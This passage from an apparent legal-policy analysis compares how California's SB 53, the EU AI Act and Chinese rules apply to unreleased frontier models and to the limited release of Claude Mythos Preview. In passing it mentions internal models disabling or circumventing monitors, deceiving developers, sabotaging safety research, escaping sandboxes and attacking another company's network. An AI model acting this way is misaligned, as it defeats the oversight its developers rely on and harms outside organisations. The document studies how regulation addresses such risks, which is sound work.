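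A company that relies on automated monitors to supervise its internal agents would need a better form of supervision before a model reached the second tier. But the tiers don't specify any test score, and OpenAI calls them exploratory except where they deal with self-improvement. It would be very hard for an outsider to prove that a particular model had reached a given tier.

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plans for complying with SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its framework covers "AI sabotage" as well as loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. Sabotage is especially relevant to internal use because a model with access to training code and safety research can do more damage than it could as a customer's chatbot.

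Anthropic has a separate voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In April 2026, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports that Anthropic writes under that policy. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require a review of this kind.

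A November 2025 framework text on METR's website (METR, 2025) addresses internal use more explicitly than OpenAI's framework does. It is written from a developer's point of view, covers models that the company will "develop, make available on the market, or use", and has a subsection on internal-use risk reports. OpenAI could have organised its document the same way.

### False statements and penalties

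Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

On its wording, the ban covers the confidential summaries for Cal OES, because it isn't limited to public statements or released models. A company could hardly claim to have acted reasonably if it wrote that no internal model had ever got past its monitors while its engineers were repairing a monitor that an internal model had just disabled. A company that never mentions the model is safer because silence isn't normally a statement, although an omission can make a statement misleading.

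Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum was $10 million before legislators amended the bill, according to the Assembly committee.

The statute doesn't specify how to count violations. If each missed summary is a separate violation, a company that sends none for a year could be fined up to $4 million. That is less than 1% of the revenue of any large frontier developer. The EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover.

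These penalties don't apply to smaller frontier developers. The laboratory with three billion dollars from investors isn't allowed to make false statements about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for making them. The law also doesn't let the state order any developer to stop using a model. SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

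Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2030, but legislators dropped this requirement before the final vote.

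### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

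OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), which it said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, only approximate ones. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity.

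The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute concerns a released model, but it shows how hard it may be to enforce a framework against the company that wrote it. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests. If the model had been unreleased, the Midas Project would probably not have had a system card to compare with the framework, and might never have known about the rating.

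OpenAI has since separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. The Frontier Governance Framework covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU Code, while OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The company could now argue that breaking a promise in the Preparedness Framework doesn't violate SB 53, since the penalty applies to a developer that fails to follow its "own frontier AI framework". There is no evidence that OpenAI made the change for this reason. The ban on misleading statements would still cover what it says about its voluntary practices.

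Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026 that the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for incident reporting. The attack involved an unreleased model.

### Attempts to strengthen or override the law

Two weeks after that hearing, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the law to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI also calls for stronger protection against models that circumvent internal security controls, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety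 laws*.

At present a developer has to describe how it manages the risk of circumvention, but it can choose its own methods. OpenAI's proposal would make monitoring compulsory, at least during training and testing. The proposal doesn't clearly cover a finished model that staff use for everyday work.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original one. Wiener had already predicted in February that independent audits might return under California's next governor.

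The federal government has been pushing against state AI regulation. SB 53 became law after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that seeks a uniform national policy and discourages states from regulating AI. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener objects that the administration wants to stop the states from acting while doing nothing itself.

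An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but Congress could override SB 53 by passing a law, or a court could find that it conflicts with existing federal law. In either case, SB 53 doesn't apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". It also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which could matter for a model that a company builds for the government and never sells to anyone else.

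In August 2026, with no federal framework from Congress, OpenAI was still describing state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. In November, Ziosi treated SB 53 as a law California was still working out how to implement, and reported that it had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. SB 53's duties on internal use therefore remain in place for now.

A federal law wouldn't necessarily remove these requirements. SB 53 allows Cal OES to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state's incident reporting, but not in place of frameworks or internal-use summaries. If Congress regulated frontier AI without overriding state law, a large developer would have to comply with the federal rules and still send its summaries to Cal OES.

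## What Chinese rules reach before a model is offered to the public

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use generative AI technology" without offering such a service. A developer in Hangzhou could therefore train a model with 5 x 10^26 operations, give it to 3,000 engineers and have it write the code for its successor without having any duties under the Measures.

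The exemption covers both research and use, for any purpose and on any scale. The EU's exclusions are narrower because they generally end when a company puts a system to use, unless the system's only purpose is scientific research. But the Chinese exemption removes only the duties in the Measures, so the Personal Information Protection Law would still apply if the Hangzhou developer trained its model on people's private messages.

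The exemption's wording is less clear for companies that have both a public chatbot and internal models, as most large developers do. One English translation exempts bodies that "have not provided" services to the public. Another, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), exempts those that "do not provide" them. Under either wording, the first sentence of Article 2 still limits the Measures to public services, so a company with a public chatbot does not lose the exemption for everything it does.

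A regulator would have a better argument under Articles 7 and 8, which impose duties on "providers" when they pre-train models and label data. A company with a chatbot is a provider, so these duties might cover training the chatbot's successor. This is plausible for a model the company plans to launch, but much less so for one it will never offer to anyone.

### How the exemption came about

The Cyberspace Administration's first draft, published on 11 April 2023, had no such exemption. It mentioned developing generative AI products as well as using them, so a laboratory couldn't be sure its work before launch was outside the rules. Companies would have had to apply for a security assessment before offering any generative AI product to the public. If a model produced unlawful content, the provider would have had three months to retrain it.

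Public comments closed on 10 May, and the regulator adopted the Measures on 23 May. The final text added the exemption, required security assessments only for services that could influence public opinion, and replaced the three-month deadline with a duty to act "promptly".

The changes followed comments from outside the government and suited China's economic position at the time. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, explain that after the release of ChatGPT, China prioritised economic stimulus and flexible regulation to help its companies catch up with American developers. The legal scholar Liming Wang argued that falling behind in technology was the greatest danger China faced. Article 3 of the Measures provides for "tolerant and cautious" management, and Articles 5 and 6 encourage innovation in models, chips and software.

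The exemption also did little to undermine the regulator's goals, because the Measures are mainly about content. They forbid material that incites subversion or promotes ethnic hatred, make providers responsible for what their services produce, and require them to handle complaints from the public. These duties are designed for services with an audience. A model that only engineers can use can't spread rumours to millions of people, although it could still attack another company's network.

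### When a developer becomes a provider

Under Article 22, a provider is any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide generative AI services, including "through programmable interfaces" (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model. A developer that sells access to the public through an API can therefore be a provider even if it has no website or app of its own. An internal API that only the company's own software can call doesn't offer anything to the public. Access limited to business customers is harder to classify.

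Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Measures don't define the phrase, but a general chatbot that discusses politics with millions of people is an obvious candidate. A public tool that only repairs spreadsheet formulas probably isn't, although the rest of the Measures would still apply to it.

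The filing procedure comes from an older regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. A separate regulation on synthetic content requires "technical supporters" to file as well as service providers, according to the law firm Han Kun's overview of Chinese AI rules (2026). A developer that supplies the model behind someone else's app may therefore have to file, but only because the app offers a service.

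### What the filing reveals about development

A developer that files for launch must account for work it did months earlier. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and foundation models from lawful sources, to have consent or another legal basis for using personal information, and to take steps to improve data quality. Under Article 19, regulators inspecting a service can ask about the source, scale and type of the training data, how staff labelled it, and how the algorithm works.

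Mint's *China is worried AI threatens party rule* reports that Beijing formalised rules in November 2025 requiring companies to filter politically sensitive content out of their training data. Chatbots must also pass an ideological test before they are released to the public.

A company that expects to launch a model therefore has good reason to follow the data rules from the first day of training, because replacing noncompliant data after a hundred-day run could mean repeating the run. So the Measures indirectly influence unreleased models.

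This influence depends on the developer planning a public launch. Suppose the Hangzhou developer finishes training in July, lets staff use the model over the summer and plans to release it publicly in October. It has to complete the assessment and filing for the launch, but the Measures don't require it to tell the regulator anything when internal use begins. If it cancels the launch in September before filing, the regulator may never examine the model. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes China's system as a gate at the point of release. Such a gate can stop a dangerous product from reaching the public, but it doesn't apply to a model that stays inside the company.

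An internal model might still be mentioned in another model's filing. If the developer used it to generate training data for a smaller public model, it would be one of the sources of that data. A regulator could ask about it under Article 19, but the questions would concern the data and the public service, not what the larger model can do or how staff use it.

The test is also narrow. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Mint that political content has always been the Communist Party's top priority, although some officials care deeply about other social effects, especially on children. Chinese chatbots do well on some safety measures, such as avoiding violence and pornography, but Sheehan said they can be easier than American ones to trick into giving dangerous information in English. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't help with a cyberattack or work around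 its monitors.

Penalties also focus on the service. Under Article 21, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws. If those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A suspension would not stop the use of a model that has never been part of a public service.

### Rules that don't need a public service

Several other Chinese rules and promises apply to AI development more directly. They differ a great deal in legal force.

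| Rule | Legal force | Trigger | Status in late 2026 | Does it reach a model kept inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review measures | Binding, with penalties through other laws | Research or development that may pose ethical risks | General measures from 2023; AI measures in force since March 2026, on trial | Yes |
| Cybersecurity Law | Binding | Operating a computer network in China | Amended version in force since January 2026 | Yes, but mainly the network around it |
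| AI Safety Governance Framework | Advisory | None | Version 3.0 published in September 2026 | Yes, as advice |
| National standards | Mandatory or recommended | Depends on the standard | Mandatory standard for AI agents still in drafting | Depends on the standard |
| Industry safety commitments | Voluntary | A company's signature | Signed since 2024 | In part |
| Export controls on AI | Registration binding, licensing rules in draft | Transfer of technology abroad | Proposed in October 2026 | Only if the technology leaves China |

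### Ethics review

China's ethics rules come closest to filling the gap, because they apply to research itself. In 2023 ten government departments issued trial measures on ethics review for science and technology in general. Ten departments then issued a version for AI, which was announced on 3 April 2026. The Chinese text reproduced by the Institute of Physics (2026) is dated 20 March.

Article 2 of China's AI ethics review rules, translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, covers AI research, development and other activities in China that may pose risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. It does not mention customers or release. It could cover training a frontier model or using an internal agent to improve training code. Ordinary office use of a finished model, such as summarising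 meetings, fits less well because it is hard to describe as a "science and technology activity".

The person in charge of a project applies to the company's ethics committee, or to an outside service centre if the company has no suitable committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, testing methods and expected uses, and includes a risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it, though it can extend the deadline in complex cases. It normally reviews approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them.

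Geopolitechs interprets this as a procedure that a project must pass before it begins, and compares the continuing supervision to the regulation of medicines. On that reading, China requires a review earlier than the EU's Code of Practice does, since the Code's full risk assessment is due only when a model goes on the market. But in China the company's own committee usually conducts the review, so the company has some influence over how strict it is.

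Some projects also need a second review by experts whom a local authority or a government department brings together. The list covers three kinds of development:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, applications and systems able to influence public opinion, mobilise society or shape social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations involving risks to safety or health.

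The second category matters most to a frontier developer. It resembles Article 17 of the Interim Measures, but it covers developing a model with a certain capability, even without a public service. A large language model that writes persuasive essays could qualify while only its developer has access. The third category is less likely to cover a coding agent, unless access to computer systems counts as a safety risk in itself.

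The two reviews could take 60 days in total. If the Hangzhou developer wanted to start training on 1 April 2027 and its committee accepted the application on 25 January, the committee would have until 24 February to decide. If the company then applied to the experts immediately, they would have another 30 days, until 26 March. After that, the committee would normally review the project at least every six months instead of every twelve.

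Under Article 26, an activity may not need expert review if it is already subject to filing or approval under the rules on generative AI and that process includes ethical requirements. The industry ministry's explanation of the measures (2026) presents this as a way to reduce the burden on companies. But a model that will never be released publicly has no such filing, so it could face a stricter ethics procedure than a similar model being prepared for release. Article 26 only provides an exemption from expert review. It does not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs states that they must.

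A company has to use a national platform to register its committee and any project on the expert list, and report on them every year. This gives the government a formal way to learn about a model even if the company never releases it. For a project outside the list, the government may receive only the annual report on the committee's work.

The measures are less well suited to the most dangerous capabilities. Committees must consider whether a model remains robust in extreme conditions, whether users can control and intervene in it, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. They must also consider fairness, privacy, transparency and record-keeping. A committee could therefore ask about loss of control, but no article requires tests for cyberattacks, weapons or automated AI research. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management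 Services*, a translation of the earlier draft, summarises the purpose as confirming that technology doesn't endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order".

The measures use mandatory language, and Article 32 provides for investigation and punishment, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "trial guideline" in English. They set no fines of their own but refer to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and other statutes, so any penalty for skipping a review would depend on what those laws allow.

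In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme to explore how AI ethics reviews should work, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The pilot is taking place in provincial-level regions that have national zones for AI innovation.

### The Cybersecurity Law

As a statute, the Cybersecurity Law outranks all the ministerial measures. It applies to network operators, including the owners and managers of computer networks, so it covers a developer's internal servers whether or not the public can use them. Operators must protect their networks against intrusion, keep logs for at least six months and prepare for security incidents. These requirements should make it harder to steal an unreleased model's weights.

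An amendment in force since 1 January 2026 added Article 20, the law's first provision on AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, and to improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It doesn't require developers to test a model, report its capabilities or limit what staff do with it.

The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious network security failures to 10 million yuan. A developer could be penalized if its model weights leaked through poor security, but protecting its servers well would satisfy these duties even if the model were extremely dangerous. Article 20 is more important as a basis for future rules, since regulators can now cite a statute when they write more detailed requirements for AI.

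### The safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control more directly than any of China's binding rules. According to Prothom Alo's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the first version, from September 2024, warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. Version 2.0, from September 2025, also raised the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and added a principle of "preventing loss of control".

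Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework also introduced principles for grading risks and expanded the measures covering an AI system's whole life cycle, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Regulators, research organisations and leading companies worked on this version together (Lin, 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) succeeded the previous version on 14 September 2026. Its preface warns that AI is showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace, and that its development may move beyond what humans can foresee and control. This is close to the concern about internal models that help build their successors. The framework also includes safety guidelines for developing models, so its advice begins before release.

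But the framework is only advice. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it, and Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) notes that the Cyberspace Administration guided the work. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described the framework as setting out recommendations. Companies have reason to take these seriously because their main regulator guided the work, but ignoring them does not in itself break the law.

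### Standards, agents and industry promises

Under Chinese law, companies must follow mandatory national standards, while recommended standards are voluntary unless another rule or a contract makes them binding. TC260 also publishes practice guides, one step below recommended standards, such as a January 2026 draft on AI application security that Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Ant Group helped write. Regulators can use such documents to see what companies are able to do before making anything compulsory.

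Most of the detailed requirements so far, including the standard that regulators consult when assessing chatbots, concern public services. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that authorities had begun building a safety benchmark for large models. It is meant to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false information presented as fact). A benchmark could measure internal models as well as public ones, but a rule would first have to require the test.

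Rules on AI agents may be more relevant. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that three government bodies issued a policy in May 2026 naming "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of the research group Concordia AI says would be the world's first. The standard would cover a developer's internal coding agents if it applied to every agent in operation, but not if it applied only to products and services.

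In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be more transparent. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, had already signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are also voluntary and cover the security of unreleased weights. Some of these promises could apply to internal models, but breaking them carries no legal penalty in itself.

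### Export controls

Proposed export controls could also apply to unreleased models. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, 23 of them related to AI. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that a model would need an export licence if it had at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10^26 operations to train or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. The compute threshold is the same as California's. The draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing malicious code, evading cyber defences, escaping sandboxes or copying itself.

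Unlike the Interim Measures, the draft covers models based on what they are and can do, but a specific event must still trigger it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the triggers as selling or licensing the technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign entity. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that running a covered model on servers overseas would count as an export. Giving people abroad online access to a model in China would not, according to a state media account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

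A developer that keeps its strongest model on servers in Hangzhou therefore does not have to register or license it. But if the developer moves the weights abroad, an unreleased model may face stricter control than a published one, because the proposal exempts open-source technology already in the public domain.

The ministries expected to take comments for a month, and Bloomberg still described the ban as a proposal in November. But companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by 22 October. ChinaTalk sees registration as a way for Beijing to gather data before deciding what to license. Registration will inform the government only about models that companies export.

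### A deliberate exemption or a gap?

The exemption was probably deliberate, because the regulator published a broader text, received comments and then added a sentence that names research, development and use. People familiar with the government's thinking told Mint that the authorities still worry that too much regulation would leave China in second place behind the United States. On this view, the state lets companies experiment freely and intervenes when they are about to release the results to the public.

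When officials chose in 2023 not to burden research or business use, content was the main concern. They may not have considered whether to regulate a model able to hack other companies' networks during a test. The first safety framework with an explicit loss-of-control scenario came out 14 months after the Measures. The Standard reports that by September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, was calling for vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems. Such escapes and attacks can happen long before a company files for a launch.

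Informal supervision may cover some of what the written rules leave out. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI recently released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities after a series of government signals. Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3. If government pressure caused these changes, it affected models before the public could use them.

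The companies may also have had their own reasons for the changes, since hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The changes concern the versions that companies release, so a developer could weaken the public version while its researchers keep using the original. Ding and Anderson don't report that officials checked for this.

*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), on the technology site Wccftech, reports official contact more directly. It says officials met Alibaba and ByteDance to "lock down access" shortly after Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed cyber defenders. Such meetings would let the state influence a company without a filing or a published rule. But the report is about restricting access and preventing theft, so it isn't evidence that officials inspect how staff use unreleased models.

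The Standard notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, a measure Anthropic has advocated, and relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. So there is stronger evidence that the state influences what companies release than that it also informally supervises the models they keep for themselves, which is mostly an inference.

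Formal rules may move in that direction. In November 2026 an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planner, said that the country intends to embed security measures in the development process, according to Ding and Anderson. A general AI law could require such measures even when no service is offered to the public. The State Council put such a law on its legislative plan in June 2023, but more than three years later a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was still "accelerating research" into broader AI legislation, Prothom Alo reports.

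## Borderline cases of staff abroad, selected partners and shelved models

The five cases in the table rest on the following assumptions. Each model took 5 x 10^26 operations to train, which puts it above both compute thresholds. Each developer earns more than $500 million a year and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The first four developers are American and do not offer the model to anyone in mainland China.

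| Case | Rules | Answer | Deciding provision | Document owed | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Used only by staff in California | EU | Not covered | Article 2(1)(a) | None | Staff in the Union use the model or its output |
| | California | Covered | Section 22757.12(a)(10) and (d) | Framework; summaries for Cal OES | Revenue of $500 million or less |
| | China | Not covered | Article 2 | None | A service for the mainland public |
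| 2. Opened to staff in an EU office | EU | System covered; model disputed | Article 3(11) for the system; Recital 97 for the model | None for a coding agent; notification, framework and Model Report if the model counts | For the model, work unrelated to any product or to people's rights |
| | California | Covered | As in case 1 | As in case 1 | As in case 1 |
| | China | Not covered | Article 2 | None | As in case 1 |
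| 3. Given only to vetted partners | EU | Disputed while partners are American; covered once businesses in the Union have access | Articles 3(9) and 3(10) | Notification, framework and Model Report | No partner can use it in the Union |
| | California | Covered, as a deployment | Sections 22757.11(e) and 22757.12(c) | Transparency report, plus the documents in case 1 | Partners get access mainly to evaluate the model |
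| | China | Not covered | Article 2 | None | As in case 1 |
| 4. Shelved, then used to train later models | EU | Disputed | Article 3(63) and Recital 97 | Notification for the planned release; Model Report if the model counts | It is a version of a model already sold in the Union |
| | California | Covered | Section 22757.12(a)(7), (a)(10) and (d) | Framework; summaries for Cal OES | Staff stop using it, which ends the summaries |
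| | China | Not covered | Article 2 | None | As in case 1 |
| 5. Chinese model used by staff, then sold to Chinese businesses | EU | Not covered | Article 2(1)(a) | None | One business customer in the Union |
| | California | Disputed | Section 22757.11(h) | Framework, summaries and transparency report, if the law applies | A customer or an office in California |
| | China | Not covered for staff; disputed for sales | Articles 2 and 22 | User agreements if the service is public; also a security assessment and algorithm filing if it can sway opinion | Open registration, or a customer's public app |

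### Staff in California and in an EU office

SB 53 has no condition about where a developer's staff work, so giving a Dublin office access to the model normally does not change the developer's obligations under the statute. The position is less clear if the Dublin office is a separate company, because SB 53 does not define "third party". If an Irish subsidiary were a third party, giving it the model would be a deployment, and the developer would have to publish a transparency report on a model that no customer had seen. A court would probably avoid that result, since the statute treats the corporate group as one business when measuring revenue.

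In the EU, a separate subsidiary weakens the developer's position. Article 3(11) covers systems supplied either for the provider's own use or "directly to the deployer". A Californian parent that gives its coding agent to an Irish subsidiary has arguably done the latter, in which case the meaning of "own use" doesn't matter. The parent would also find it harder to argue that the model never left the developer, especially if the subsidiary pays for it.

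Pistillo quotes the Commission's Blue Guide, which dates putting into service from "first use within the Union by the end user". On a literal reading, an engineer from San Francisco who opens the agent in a Paris hotel has put it into service. But the same definition requires use for the intended purpose, and the guide treats a product as available on the Union market only if someone intends it for end use there. A company that restricts access to the United States therefore has a good argument that one stray login does not put the agent into service, but the argument is much weaker if there are fifty such logins a month.

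The answer for the system also assumes that what the Dublin staff use is an "AI system" under the Act. In September, the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) still found the Act's key definitions fundamentally unclear, especially that of "AI system". A coding agent with an interface and access to tools almost certainly counts as one. Bare weights on a server that interpretability researchers study might not, and then only the disputed argument about the model would remain.

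Letting employees in a Shanghai office use an internal model would not bring the model under China's Interim Measures, because employees aren't the public there either. Research done in that office could still need an ethics review.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding software flaws. The programme's page, *Project Glasswing*, names twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access. All twelve partners were based in the United States, according to Antena 3's *Mythos, AI-ul capabil de atacuri cibernetice la scară largă, rămâne inaccesibil*, which relays reporting by Politico.

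Access cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to cover it, enough for 800 billion output tokens if partners spent the credits on nothing else. Partners could use the model through Anthropic's own interface or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had already found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic didn't name the countries, but a Financial Times list reproduced in Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* includes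 seven EU member states: Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. New partners had to meet security requirements before they could log in, so some may have gained access long after the announcement.

European regulators initially had very little information about Anthropic's Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested it by mid-April, while Germany's cybersecurity agency had only talked to its developers. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission had received "certain information". He argued that Anthropic, as a signatory of the Code of Practice, had to assess and reduce risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*.

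By early May the two sides had met four or five times. Regnier now wanted transparency, assurances and a full picture of the risks to European companies and consumers, the Azerbaijani news agency Report wrote in *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). He insisted that access was not the issue. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested the model, he didn't answer directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being pressed.

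Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Agreeing on terms took more than three months. One open point was how much Anthropic could see of European systems while ENISA used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The White House then restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain.

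On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later model in the series. Neither ENISA nor the British institute got the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Business Today had listed ENISA among the organisations with access in June, but it had evidently mistaken the offer of access for access itself.

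The Commission thus got meetings and some information, and five months after the first release another EU body tested a model that was no longer the latest. Regnier credited "constructive engagement". The Commission had gained its enforcement powers five weeks earlier, which may have helped, but it didn't claim to have used them.

### When limited outside access counts as release

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act sets a minimum number of users. In California, making a model available to "a third party" counts as deployment, and the EU definition depends on the *first* time a model is made available. Vetted partners are still outsiders, so giving the model to 200 of them makes it available outside the company.

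Under California's SB 53, giving partners access to a model counts as deployment unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Project Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to scan and repair their own software, so this was a deployment, and Anthropic had to publish a transparency report by the time access began. Its system card for the model, which contains evaluation methods and results, can serve as that report if it includes everything the statute lists. A developer may redact details to protect cybersecurity or public safety, which is useful for a model withheld because of its hacking capabilities. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

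Giving the British institute access to the model wasn't deployment, because the institute's tests were meant only to evaluate it. ENISA's access is harder to classify. Anthropic hasn't deployed Mythos 5 by giving ENISA access if the agency mostly measures what the model can do, but it probably has if the agency mostly looks for security holes in the EU's own networks. "Purpose" in SB 53 relates to the developer's act of making the model available, so Anthropic's reasons should count for more than what a partner later does with the model, although contracts, prices and usage logs would be evidence of those reasons.

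For the EU, the relevant questions are whether the supply was commercial and whether it took place on the Union market. The first is fairly easy to answer. Pistillo notes that, under the Blue Guide, whether a non-profit body is acting commercially depends on how regular its supplies are, what the product is like and what the supplier intends. He also cites a 2024 directive whose preamble treats software supplied for a price as commercial. Anthropic's business is selling models, and it sold metered access at a published rate through ordinary cloud channels. The credits don't change this, because the Act also counts supply that is free of charge.

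Anthropic's better argument in April was that it had supplied nothing on the Union market if only American staff of American partners could use the model. But companies the size of Microsoft and JPMorganChase have staff in Europe, and the argument would weaken considerably if Anthropic's terms let a partner's engineers in Munich log in. Once a business in one of the seven member states had access, the argument no longer held, and Mythos Preview was on the Union market even though the public couldn't buy it.

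In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS suggested that Anthropic could probably also rely on the exclusion for research, testing and development before market placement. That exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but CMS thought Project Glasswing likely wasn't testing of that kind. Anthropic's description of the model as a "gated research preview" gives this view some support. But the partners were using the model as a tool to test real code of their own. Anthropic would also have to show that paid access for European businesses wasn't already market placement.

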